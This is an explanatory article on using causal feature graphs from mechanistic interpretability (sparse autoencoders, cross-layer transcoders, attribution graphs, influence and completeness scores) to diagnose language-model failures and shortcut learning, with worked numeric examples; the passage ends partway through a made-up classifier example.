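# Using causal graphs of a language model's internal features to diagnose failures and shortcut use

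## Failures, shortcuts and the parts of a feature graph

A feature graph is a diagram of part of the computation inside a language model, a neural network that continues text by scoring possible next words. Its nodes represent recognisable pieces of information, such as the mention of a woman or the name of a sport, and its arrows show how these affect one another and the model's output. Feature graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can understand. One use for them is diagnosis, which means finding out why a model gave a wrong answer, or whether it reached a right answer in a way that will fail in other cases.

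In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their short professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every example right by using either the work described or gender. On biographies of men and women from both professions, its answers followed gender more closely than profession. Deleting the obvious gendered words might not have helped much. The biographies come from *Bias in Bios* (2019), in which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues found that some gender bias in occupation classification remained after they removed first names and pronouns, because other words in a biography can stand in for gender.

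### Right and wrong answers, intended and unintended routes

Gender was a shortcut for this classifier. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in familiar data but is not what the task is about, so that relying on it fails when the two come apart. Here they come apart with the first male nurse. Until then the answers look fine, which is why it helps to keep the correctness of an answer separate from the route to it. The biographies could produce all four combinations:

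| | Intended route | Unintended route |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | A woman's biography describes ward work, and the classifier answers "nurse" because of the ward work. | The classifier answers "nurse" for the same biography because of the word "she". |
| **Wrong answer** | A male nurse's biography lists mostly lectures and publications, and the classifier answers "professor" because of them. | A male nurse's biography describes ward work, and the classifier answers "professor" because of the word "he". |

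Accuracy determines only the row of this table, which is whether the answer was right. A diagnosis also has to determine the column, which is whether the model took the intended route. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Microsoft Research, 2025), which stress-tested six flagship models on medical benchmarks, gives an example of a right answer by an unintended route. A model correctly answered a question about an image even though the image was missing and the answer choices had been reordered. Mistakes by the intended route get less attention but matter just as much for diagnosis. Some errors occur because the model misjudges relevant evidence, so there is no shortcut to find.

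The idea of shortcut learning predates today's language models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) brought together failures that researchers had been treating as separate problems. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays did well at the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out that a test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot expose such a shortcut, because the cue still predicts the right answer there. They also conceded that the intended solution depends on the observer, which means that calling a rule a shortcut assumes a view of what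 the task is.

For language, the standard early demonstration is *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). It studies natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. The same check gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge". The paper tested four models that scored highly on MNLI, a widely used inference benchmark. Their accuracy mostly fell below 10% on sentence pairs where word overlap and two related rules of thumb mislead, although guessing would have given 50%. In their training data, 2,158 examples supported the word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it, so training did little to favor a better rule.

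Those models were small, and McCoy and colleagues had trained them on MNLI itself. Much larger current models still rely on that benchmark's wording. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the reasoning model Grok 4.7, on 368 inference items too new for any of the models to have seen. Some items copied MNLI's style, including its frequent use of negation in contradictions, while others avoided the best-known cues. With all nouns deleted, every model kept more of its above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removes the small words that carry the cues, the order reversed in all seven models they tried. The cue-free items were also longer, so the two sets differ in more than cues, but length does not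 easily explain the reversal. The same models scored 93–98% on intact cue-free items, so they can draw the inference without the cue, and a high MNLI score does not show whether they used it.

Other shortcuts are harder to spot than a stray "not". In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that models tie the grammatical pattern of a question to its subject area. One model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same grammar as "Where is Paris located?". The model might simply have memorised a link between Paris and France, so their controlled experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned the OLMo-2 models on data in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern and 93% when antonyms changed the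 meaning, but only 40% when the pattern came from another subject area.

A shortcut can also be a habit that is nearly always correct. In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small open models by rewarding only their final answers, then changed the rules of arithmetic in the prompt, for example by putting addition before multiplication. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 79% to 44%. In its written working, the model often restated the new rule and then applied the old one. This model is well behind the current state of the art, and the study did not test very large models.

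### Why behaviour leaves the cause open

All these experiments change the input and watch the output. This is enough to show that something is wrong, and often which cue matters, but it is a weaker guide to the cause. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three internal causes that can produce similar behaviour: too little weight on a relevant part of the input, too much weight on an irrelevant part, and a bias in the model's internal representations. For example, if the classifier labels a male nurse a professor, it may have given too little weight to his ward work, given too much weight to "he", or favoured "professor" regardless of what the biography contained. Each of these causes needs a different repair, even though the output is the same.

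A model's general preference for one answer can distort behavioural tests. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer for 87% of them, compared with 52% on intact text. Measured by raw accuracy, the model kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. When they subtracted each answer's average score to cancel the general preference, it kept 49%. So about a third of the apparent loss came from a drift towards one answer, which a reader of the raw scores would have attributed to the missing nouns.

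A better-designed test can rule out one explanation at a time, but only if somebody has thought of that explanation. Feature graphs are an attempt to look directly at the steps between input and output, and reading one requires some knowledge of what those steps are.

### What happens inside a transformer

Current language models are, with few exceptions, transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, write the work of one layer, leaving out some details, as a sum:

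new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Each layer reads the running vector at a token's position, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Because layers add to this vector instead of replacing it, a late layer can read what an early layer added.

Attention, one of the two added terms, moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head copies information from earlier tokens, drawing on some more than others. The other term, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

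Eshuijs and colleagues traced a shortcut through these parts. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted actors' names into a few of the training reviews so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Accuracy on positive reviews dropped from 84% to 54% when they contained the name linked to negative reviews. MLP layers, especially the first, added information about the actor at the position of the name. A few attention heads in late layers then moved this information to the final position, where it raised the logit for the wrong label.

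### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Attention heads and whole layers are coarse units because each contributes to many unrelated tasks. Single neurons, the elementary units of an MLP layer, are not much better, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. This is probably because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them, which is called superposition. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They find these directions by training a second network. People then name each feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and describing what those have in common, and these descriptions can be wrong.

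One such second network is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It learns to rewrite an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few features:

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*

Each *v* is the direction of a feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is on the current text. Most of the *f* values are zero, because training penalises activity as well as inaccurate reconstruction. The constant *b* is the same for every text, and *ε* is the part of the vector that the SAE doesn't reproduce. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the vector has entries, and *ε* still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They give this remainder its own nodes, called error nodes, because a graph that left it out would look more complete than it is.

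An SAE describes a vector at one place in the model, but not how the next MLP layer will transform it. A transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input, again using a few active features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders and study the resulting "replacement model" in place of the original. For a given prompt, if they also hold attention and normalisation fixed, they can calculate the effect of one feature on a later one by simple multiplication and addition. However, the replacement model can reach the same output as the original by different means.

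### What makes an arrow causal

The nodes of a feature graph are usually input tokens, active features, error nodes and the logits of possible outputs. An arrow from one node to another is a claim that the first affects the second, and this claim can easily be wrong if it is based only on correlation. In a set of biographies of male professors and female nurses, a feature for female pronouns and a feature for nursing would be active on the same texts because the nurses are all women, even if neither feature affected the other.

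Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, show that a cue in the input can correlate with a label without a model depending on it. In MNLI's training data, the word "never" is associated with contradictions, with an odds ratio of 2.86, but that figure doesn't establish whether a given model uses the word. To test this, they used a language model to remove a suspected cue from examples while preserving their meaning, then measured how the classifier's prediction changed. Of ten cues that correlated with a label, the classifier BERT depended on nine, while RoBERTa, a related model with the same training data, depended on six.

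Inside a model the corresponding move is an intervention: setting an internal quantity by hand during a run and observing what changes. Ablation sets it to zero or to its average. Steering pushes it up or down. Patching, a third variant, inserts the value that the same quantity had on another input. The effect is the difference between two runs:

effect of *a* = (output measure with *a* set by hand) − (output measure in the ordinary run)

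Marks and colleagues illustrate this with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure the model's preference for "are" over "is". If inserting a neuron's value from the plural run into the singular run strongly shifts that preference, the neuron has a causal effect on the choice of verb for this pair of inputs. An arrow between two features represents the same kind of effect, but on the later feature instead of the output.

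Ameisen and colleagues checked a whole graph this way for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The graph had two main paths to "basketball", one from the words "plays" and "sport" and one from the name. If the paths run in parallel, suppressing the features on one should lower the logit for "basketball" and leave the other path mostly unchanged, which is roughly what happened. Across prompts, the effects of these interventions generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. The checks kept attention fixed, so they test what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it.

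### Three kinds of graph

Two graphs with named features and arrows between them can look alike but mean different things. In an attribution graph like those of Ameisen and colleagues, an arrow shows how much a token or feature added to a later node on a single prompt. For one misclassified biography, an arrow could show that "he" contributed to the logit for "professor", but not whether the same happens in other biographies. Tan and colleagues also draw attribution graphs, but their nodes are a model's whole internal states at each layer and position. This means they don't have to train transcoders, but their graphs lack named features.

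The arrows in a sparse feature circuit, introduced by Marks and colleagues, represent average effects over a set of examples. These effects are approximated because running every intervention would take too long. Averages suit questions about a classifier's general behaviour, but they can hide differences between examples. Effects that point in opposite directions on different examples can cancel out. When Marks and colleagues automatically grouped texts by model behaviour, some groups that had seemed to reflect one mechanism turned out to combine several.

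Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, take a third approach, partly in the hope of telling reasoning from shortcuts. They record how active 64 SAE features are on a few hundred reasoning questions, then fit linear equations that predict each feature's activity from the others, with a penalty that discourages loops. An arrow from one feature to another means that the equations use the first to predict the second. It need not match any step in the model's computation, and here it cannot match a direct one, because all 64 features come from the same layer of GPT-2 Medium and a transformer computes from one layer to the next. To score their graphs, Meherab and colleagues ablate features in the fitted equations rather than in GPT-2 Medium, so whether the arrows hold in the model itself remains to be tested.

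## How a graph is traced for a single prompt

Most tools for drawing attribution graphs build on circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. They used it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder and put it in place of the model's MLP layers. They then corrected this substitute so that it reproduced the original exactly on one prompt, calculated the graph's arrows, and cut the graph to a readable size.

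### Training the transcoder

Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder has an encoder, a vector that determines how active the feature is, and several decoders, one vector for each MLP output that it adds to. If *x*(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and *E*(ℓ) holds that layer's encoders, the activations of its features are

*a*(ℓ) = JumpReLU( *E*(ℓ) *x*(ℓ) )

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others as they are, so most features are off on any given token. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the active features of all layers so far write to it:

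*ŷ*(ℓ) = *D*(1→ℓ) *a*(1) + *D*(2→ℓ) *a*(2) + … + *D*(ℓ→ℓ) *a*(ℓ)

Here *D*(1→ℓ) holds the decoders from layer 1 to layer ℓ, and so on. Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the estimate *ŷ*(ℓ) and the true MLP output *y*(ℓ), added up over layers. The sparsity loss puts a price on active features:

sparsity loss = λ × sum over all features of tanh( *c* × decoder length × activation )

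The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The penalty on a feature is therefore about the same whether the feature is fairly active or very active, so training tends to reduce the number of active features rather than their strength. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction loss, and *c* sets how soon the penalty levels off.

The largest transcoders for the research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active on a token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, of which an average of 235 were active. Training transcoders takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. But researchers only need to train them once per model and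 can then reuse them for every prompt.

### Making the substitute exact

Attention runs as usual in the replacement model, but the transcoder's errors build up from layer to layer. Even with the largest transcoder, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original model's on only half of a set of test prompts, so a graph of the replacement model would often explain an output that the original model did not produce.

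For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output at every layer and position, and add these differences back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each earlier token) and the normalisation denominators (the numbers the model divides vectors by to control their size) at their values from the original run. Every activation and logit then matches the original exactly on this prompt.

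The match is exact by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but diverges elsewhere.

Freezing also makes the effects between features linear. A transformer has three kinds of nonlinear step, where doubling the input need not double the output: the neurons of the MLP layers, the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, and normalisation. A transcoder feature bypasses the MLP neurons because it reads the layer's input and writes straight to its output. Freezing turns the other two steps into multiplication by constants, so only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers remain between one feature's output and a later feature's input. Doubling the earlier feature's activity would therefore exactly double its direct contribution to the later one,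 regardless of the other features' activity. Each feature still has a nonlinear threshold, so the linearity applies to the feature's value before the threshold.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used this trick before Ameisen and colleagues, combining transcoders with fixed attention to get a strictly linear graph. Sparse feature circuits are not strictly linear because a path from one SAE feature to another usually runs through a nonlinear MLP layer, which is one reason their arrows are approximations.

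### Nodes and arrows

The graph has a token node for the embedding (the initial vector) of each token in the prompt, a feature node for each active feature at each position, error nodes for the differences that the local model adds back, and logit nodes for the likeliest next tokens. Arrows start at tokens, features and errors, and end at features and logits. Nothing points to an error node, so a path that leads back to one stops there without an explanation. The arrow from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

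*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*(*s*) is the activation of the source on this prompt and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the amount by which one unit of it raises the target. To get *w*, one follows every route from the source's decoders to the target's encoder, either straight along the residual stream or through attention heads with their frozen patterns, and adds up the results. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain, one backward pass from the target gives all of its incoming arrows at once. (A backward pass is the calculation that training uses to find how each earlier quantity affects a later one.) The incoming arrows of a feature add up to its value before the threshold, so the graph divides that value completely among its sources.

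Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". Three main paths lead to the answer, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features for saying that word's first letter and then features for saying "DAG". "National" contributes little, and the researchers suspect it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show.

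### Influence in a small example

An arrow gives only a direct effect, but a feature can also act through other features. A made-up graph with one token, two features (F1 and F2) and one logit is enough to show how the method counts both. Each row of the table lists what a node receives:

| Receiving node | From the token | From F1 | From F2 | From error nodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 4 | – | – | 1 | 5 |
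| F2 | 2 | 2 | – | 0 | 4 |
| Logit | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

F1 has an activation of 5 and contributes 6 to the logit, so *w*(F1→logit) is 1.2.

The first step is to drop any minus signs and divide each row by its total. F1 then supplies 0.6 of the logit's input, F2 supplies 0.3 and errors supply 0.1. The token supplies 0.8 of F1's input and errors supply 0.2. F1 and the token each supply 0.5 of F2's input. These shares form a matrix with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source. The paper reuses the letter *A* for this matrix.

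The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix *A* holds all paths of one step, *A*² all paths of two steps, and so on, so the sum over paths of every length is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. In the logit's row, *B* gives the influence of every other node on the logit:

- F2: 0.30, all of it direct
- F1: 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.75
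- Token: 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.75
- Errors: 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.25

When there are several logit nodes, the method averages their rows, weighting each by its token's probability. Every path begins at either the token or an error, so the influences of the token and the errors add up to 1. F1 and F2 lie in the middle of these paths, so their influence overlaps with the token's.

In this example, influence also predicts the effect of ablation in the local model. Setting F1 to zero removes its 6 units from the logit. It also halves F2, which removes another 1.5, as long as F2 stays above its threshold. The logit falls from 10 to 2.5, a loss of 75%.

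That agreement depends on all the arrows being positive. Suppose F2 lowered the logit by 3. The logit would start at 4, and removing F1 would lower it by 6 but also raise it by 1.5, for a net loss of 4.5. F1's influence would still be 0.75, because the calculation drops the minus sign. Influence measures how much passes through a node, and the signs on the arrows show whether the node raises or lowers the answer's logit.

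### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores summarise how much of a graph starts from something that people can interpret. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to tokens rather than error nodes. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a joint report with researchers from several AI organisations, divide the tokens' influence by the combined influence of tokens and errors, which gives 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75 in the example. This agrees with the original paper, where the score equals the total influence of the token embeddings.

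The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. It is the share of them that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes with more weight for those that have more influence on the output. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, define it in nearly these words for a chosen part of a graph, and the original paper describes it as giving "partial credit". In the example, the logit gets 0.9 of its input from non-error nodes and has weight 1, F1 gets 0.8 and has weight 0.75, and F2 gets all of it and has weight 0.30:

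completeness = (0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 + 1.0 × 0.30) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.30) ≈ 0.88

F2 counts as fully explained in the completeness score, even though half of its input comes from F1 and a fifth of F1's input is error. The replacement score also accounts for error passed on from earlier nodes. In a chain of five arrows where every node gets a tenth of its input from errors, completeness is 0.90 but the replacement score is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Long chains therefore need very good transcoders. Neither score measures faithfulness, since both describe the local replacement model and a wrong mechanism could score well.

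### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues first rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones, up to about 80% of the total. They then score each remaining arrow by its share of the target's input times the target's own influence, and keep the arrows that make up about 98% of that total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the arrows. They chose both thresholds by eye, and the choice matters a good deal, as their figures for one acronym prompt show:

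| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning lowers completeness because a removed node's contribution then counts as error. If pruning removed F2 from the small example, its 3 units would be added to the logit's error input. The token's influence, and therefore the replacement score, would drop from 0.75 to 0.48. So the scores of two graphs are comparable only if both are unpruned or were pruned in the same way.

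The remaining nodes are often near-duplicates. In the acronym graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, but for this prompt it matters only that the word starts with D. Researchers merge such features by hand into a group called a supernode. Features are also often narrower than the idea an analyst has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, so they needed a group of features to represent "say 'during'".

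Grouping features takes judgement because the right groups depend on the claim under investigation, and none of the automatic clustering methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried produced all the groups they needed. Labels can also be wrong. From examples of text, they thought one feature represented sums that end in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. They caught the mistake by plotting the feature over every possible input, which arithmetic allows but few other subjects do. A group called "male pronouns" in a graph of the biography classifier could not be checked this way.

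### Per-layer transcoders

The same procedure works with per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to the MLP output of their own layer. These have far fewer decoders and take less memory to train, but their graphs have longer paths. Models often boost the same information at several layers in a row, and a per-layer graph needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features at the first layer. The average path from token to logit was 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer one.

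Errors can enter at more points along a longer path. On another prompt, about patent examiners, the per-layer and cross-layer graphs had almost the same completeness (0.78 and 0.80), but the replacement score was 0.37 for the per-layer graph and 0.61 for the cross-layer graph.

However, the shorter cross-layer graph can leave out real steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then kept reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph shows none of this, so if the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it than the per-layer graph.

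Lindsey and colleagues tested transcoders on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones for the same number of active features, though the difference was not dramatic. Skip transcoders, which add a linear connection from the layer's input to its output, reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, but their replacement scores were mostly no better, probably because the extra connection carries errors from earlier layers forward. In another experiment on GPT-2, further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching the model's outputs better doesn't necessarily give a more complete graph.

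### Open tools

Anthropic released the method as open-source software in May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) credits the work to participants in the company's fellowship programme, working with the research group Decode Research. The library, circuit-tracer, takes a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt. By default it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. It can also trace back from the difference between two logits, which helps explain why "professor" scored higher than "nurse", for example. Users can then set features to new values and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers the same functions for a few models without programming.

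Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the library on Gemma 2 2B with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin", as Anthropic had found in its own models. When they pushed the Texas features down and pushed up features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the top answer became "Sacramento".

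Users of these tools depend on transcoders that others have trained. Version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* supports cross-layer transcoders for GPT-OSS 20B and per-layer ones for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but not the strongest current models. Training new transcoders has become easier. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) used their open library, *CLT-Forge*, to train a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for their transcoders.

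According to release notes from Decode Research, software versions before 0.3.1 made error nodes too large in graphs with skip transcoders. Replacement scores from those graphs would have been too low even if the transcoders worked correctly.

Researchers can also trace the model's own neurons instead of using transcoders. Transluce, a research organisation, does this in its ADAG library, which then clusters the neurons and generates a description of each cluster.

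### Tracing attention

Frozen attention can hide the most important step. Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly attributes this to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show how the model picked that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in this step. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position *q* to an earlier position *k* is

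score = *x*(*q*)ᵀ *W* *x*(*k*)

where *x*(*q*) and *x*(*k*) are the residual streams at the two positions and *W* is a matrix that belongs to the head. If both vectors are sums of features, multiplying out the product gives one term for every pair of features, plus terms for constants and errors. The largest terms show which pairs drew the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculate a "head loading" for each arrow, which is the amount that each head contributed to it.

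In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally" only in those heads' attention scoring, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

The method is particularly useful for multiple-choice questions, where the original graph showed little more than that the model answered "B" because of the letter B. Kamath and colleagues found that, when Haiku had to pick the year the Second World War ended, the relevant attention heads attended to the option "1945" because of "correct answer" features there. Steering experiments supported this account. Error nodes partly obscured how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

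This extension gives up some of the linearity. Two transcoder features many layers apart can interact through too many head-to-head paths to credit each head separately. Kamath and colleagues therefore used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow spans one layer. Because these arrows pass through the original MLP layers, where effects are not linear, they may hold only very close to the prompt. The scores also leave out competition between tokens, as when a head attends to one token mainly because the others scored low.

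*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that accounts for competition between tokens for attention and needs no replacement model. Relevance propagation, another way to build a graph, doesn't need one either. ACC++ starts from an attention head that attends strongly to some token. It splits the residual stream into the parts that earlier components wrote, then removes the most important parts one at a time until the head's attention to that token, calculated with the full softmax, drops below a threshold. The removed parts become arrows in the graph, and the method repeats the process for the heads they came from.

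The nodes in these graphs are whole attention heads and MLP layers, so readers have to get the meaning from labels that a language model writes for the arrows. Franco and colleagues tested whether each label fitted the contexts where its signal was strong better than it fitted random contexts. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The largest model had the smallest share of usable labels, which is discouraging for work on bigger models. Neuronpedia has since added graphs that include attention, using tools from the research group OpenMOSS.

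### Grouping features automatically

Birardi and Paulo cite a figure of about two hours for an experienced analyst to read one graph by hand. Their alternative, probe prompting, has a language model pick out the main concepts in a prompt and write four or five new sentences about them. Fixed rules then sort the features by where they are active across these sentences. Some features respond to a single word, some to a family of related words and some to a general context, while others promote an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

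The extra sentences can correct a misleading first impression of a feature. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was most active on the word "is" and looked like a detector for that word. In the extra sentences, it was active on "is", "the" and "as", each time shortly before the word "capital", so its label under the rules was "say capital".

Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic feature groups for the Dallas prompt with those in a human-annotated graph. The automatic version had a higher replacement score (0.53 against 0.30), but it used 458 features against 21, so the scores alone don't show that its groups are better. They therefore tested whether swapping groups could change the answer. Starting from prompts about 49 other states, they suppressed the groups for the original state and boosted those for Texas. The answer changed to Austin in 40 cases with the automatic Texas groups and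 in 38 with the human ones. It never changed to Austin with random features, and did so in at most 6 cases with features chosen only for their high influence.

These figures are somewhat generous, because a swap counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked. The method also did much better on some subjects than on others. It redirected 73% of answers over all pairs of states and 78% for book authors, but 42% for company founders and only 19% for painters' first names.

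## What an influential feature shows, and what explaining a failure requires

Swapping in the Texas features usually changed the answer to Austin, so those features can control the answer. Diagnosing a failure, however, requires explaining why the model got one input wrong when it gets similar ones right. The most influential feature in a graph of the failure may not explain that difference.

### What influence establishes

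Suppose the biography classifier labels a male nurse's biography "professor", and ablating one feature changes the label to "nurse". The feature is then a cause of the original label in this run, in the sense used by the philosopher James Woodward, for whom one variable causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second.

The claim is also narrow, because the same ablation might do nothing to the next biography. The result depends on the value the researcher gives the feature. If a feature is about equally active in every biography, setting it to zero may have a large effect while setting it to its average has almost none. Influence calculated from a graph is weaker evidence than an ablation, because it describes the local replacement model rather than the original model.

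What could cause an output also differs from what did cause it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate how much an SAE feature contributed to a model's response roughly as

contribution ≈ sensitivity of the response to the feature × (activity of the feature − its average activity)

Turning up a feature with high sensitivity has a large effect on the model's response. But if the feature was at its average level on a given prompt, its estimated contribution to the response is zero. So producing a failure by steering a feature upwards does not show that the feature caused the failures users reported.

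### What an explanation adds

An explanation of a failure needs five things that influence does not provide:

1. A contrast case. "Why did the classifier answer 'professor'?" has too many true answers, including that it has only two labels to choose from. "Why 'professor' here and 'nurse' for this similar biography?" excludes whatever the two runs share. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must cite a difference between their causal histories. Tan and colleagues use a contrast between tokens, asking why a model scored a wrong token above a correct one.
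2. A path from the input to the error. The account should start from words in the text and say what each later step does with them.
3. An account of what was missing. A model may fail because something that normally prevents the error did not happen. Attribution graphs contain only active features, so they leave out any feature that other features have suppressed, which matters in some hallucinations.
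4. A reason to call the cue illegitimate for the task. No intervention can supply this. A feature for "he" is a shortcut if the task is to identify someone's occupation, but a proper cue if the task is to choose the next pronoun.
5. A prediction about new inputs. The account should say which other inputs will fail and which changes to the text will prevent the failure.

The path needs its own test, because every arrow in it can be correct even if the first node does not cause the last. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, which causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive. But the boulder does not cause the hiker's survival, since the hiker would have survived without it. Similarly, "he" could activate a feature that favours "professor" while also activating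 something else that cancels the feature's effect.

A causal graph can also leave out the beginning of a path. Marks and colleagues had found a feature in Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists, but their circuit had no arrows leading into it. Mueller traced back from that feature instead of from the model's output, and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The original method had left these out because it kept only features with a large enough effect on the output.

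### An influential feature that explains none of the difference

An influential feature may not explain a failure, as a made-up example shows. A classifier must choose between "nurse", the right answer, and "professor", the wrong one. The margin is the logit for "professor" minus the logit for "nurse", so the classifier is wrong when the margin is positive.

Two nurses' biographies both mention a university degree, which activates feature A. One nurse is a man, and the word "he" activates feature B. The other is a woman whose biography describes ward work, which activates feature C. The man's biography describes ward work too, but in unusual words, and C stays silent. The classifier gets the man wrong and the woman right:

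| Contribution to the margin | Failing run | Matching success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| A (degree) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B ("he") | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C (ward work) | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| **Margin** | **3** | **−3** | **6** |

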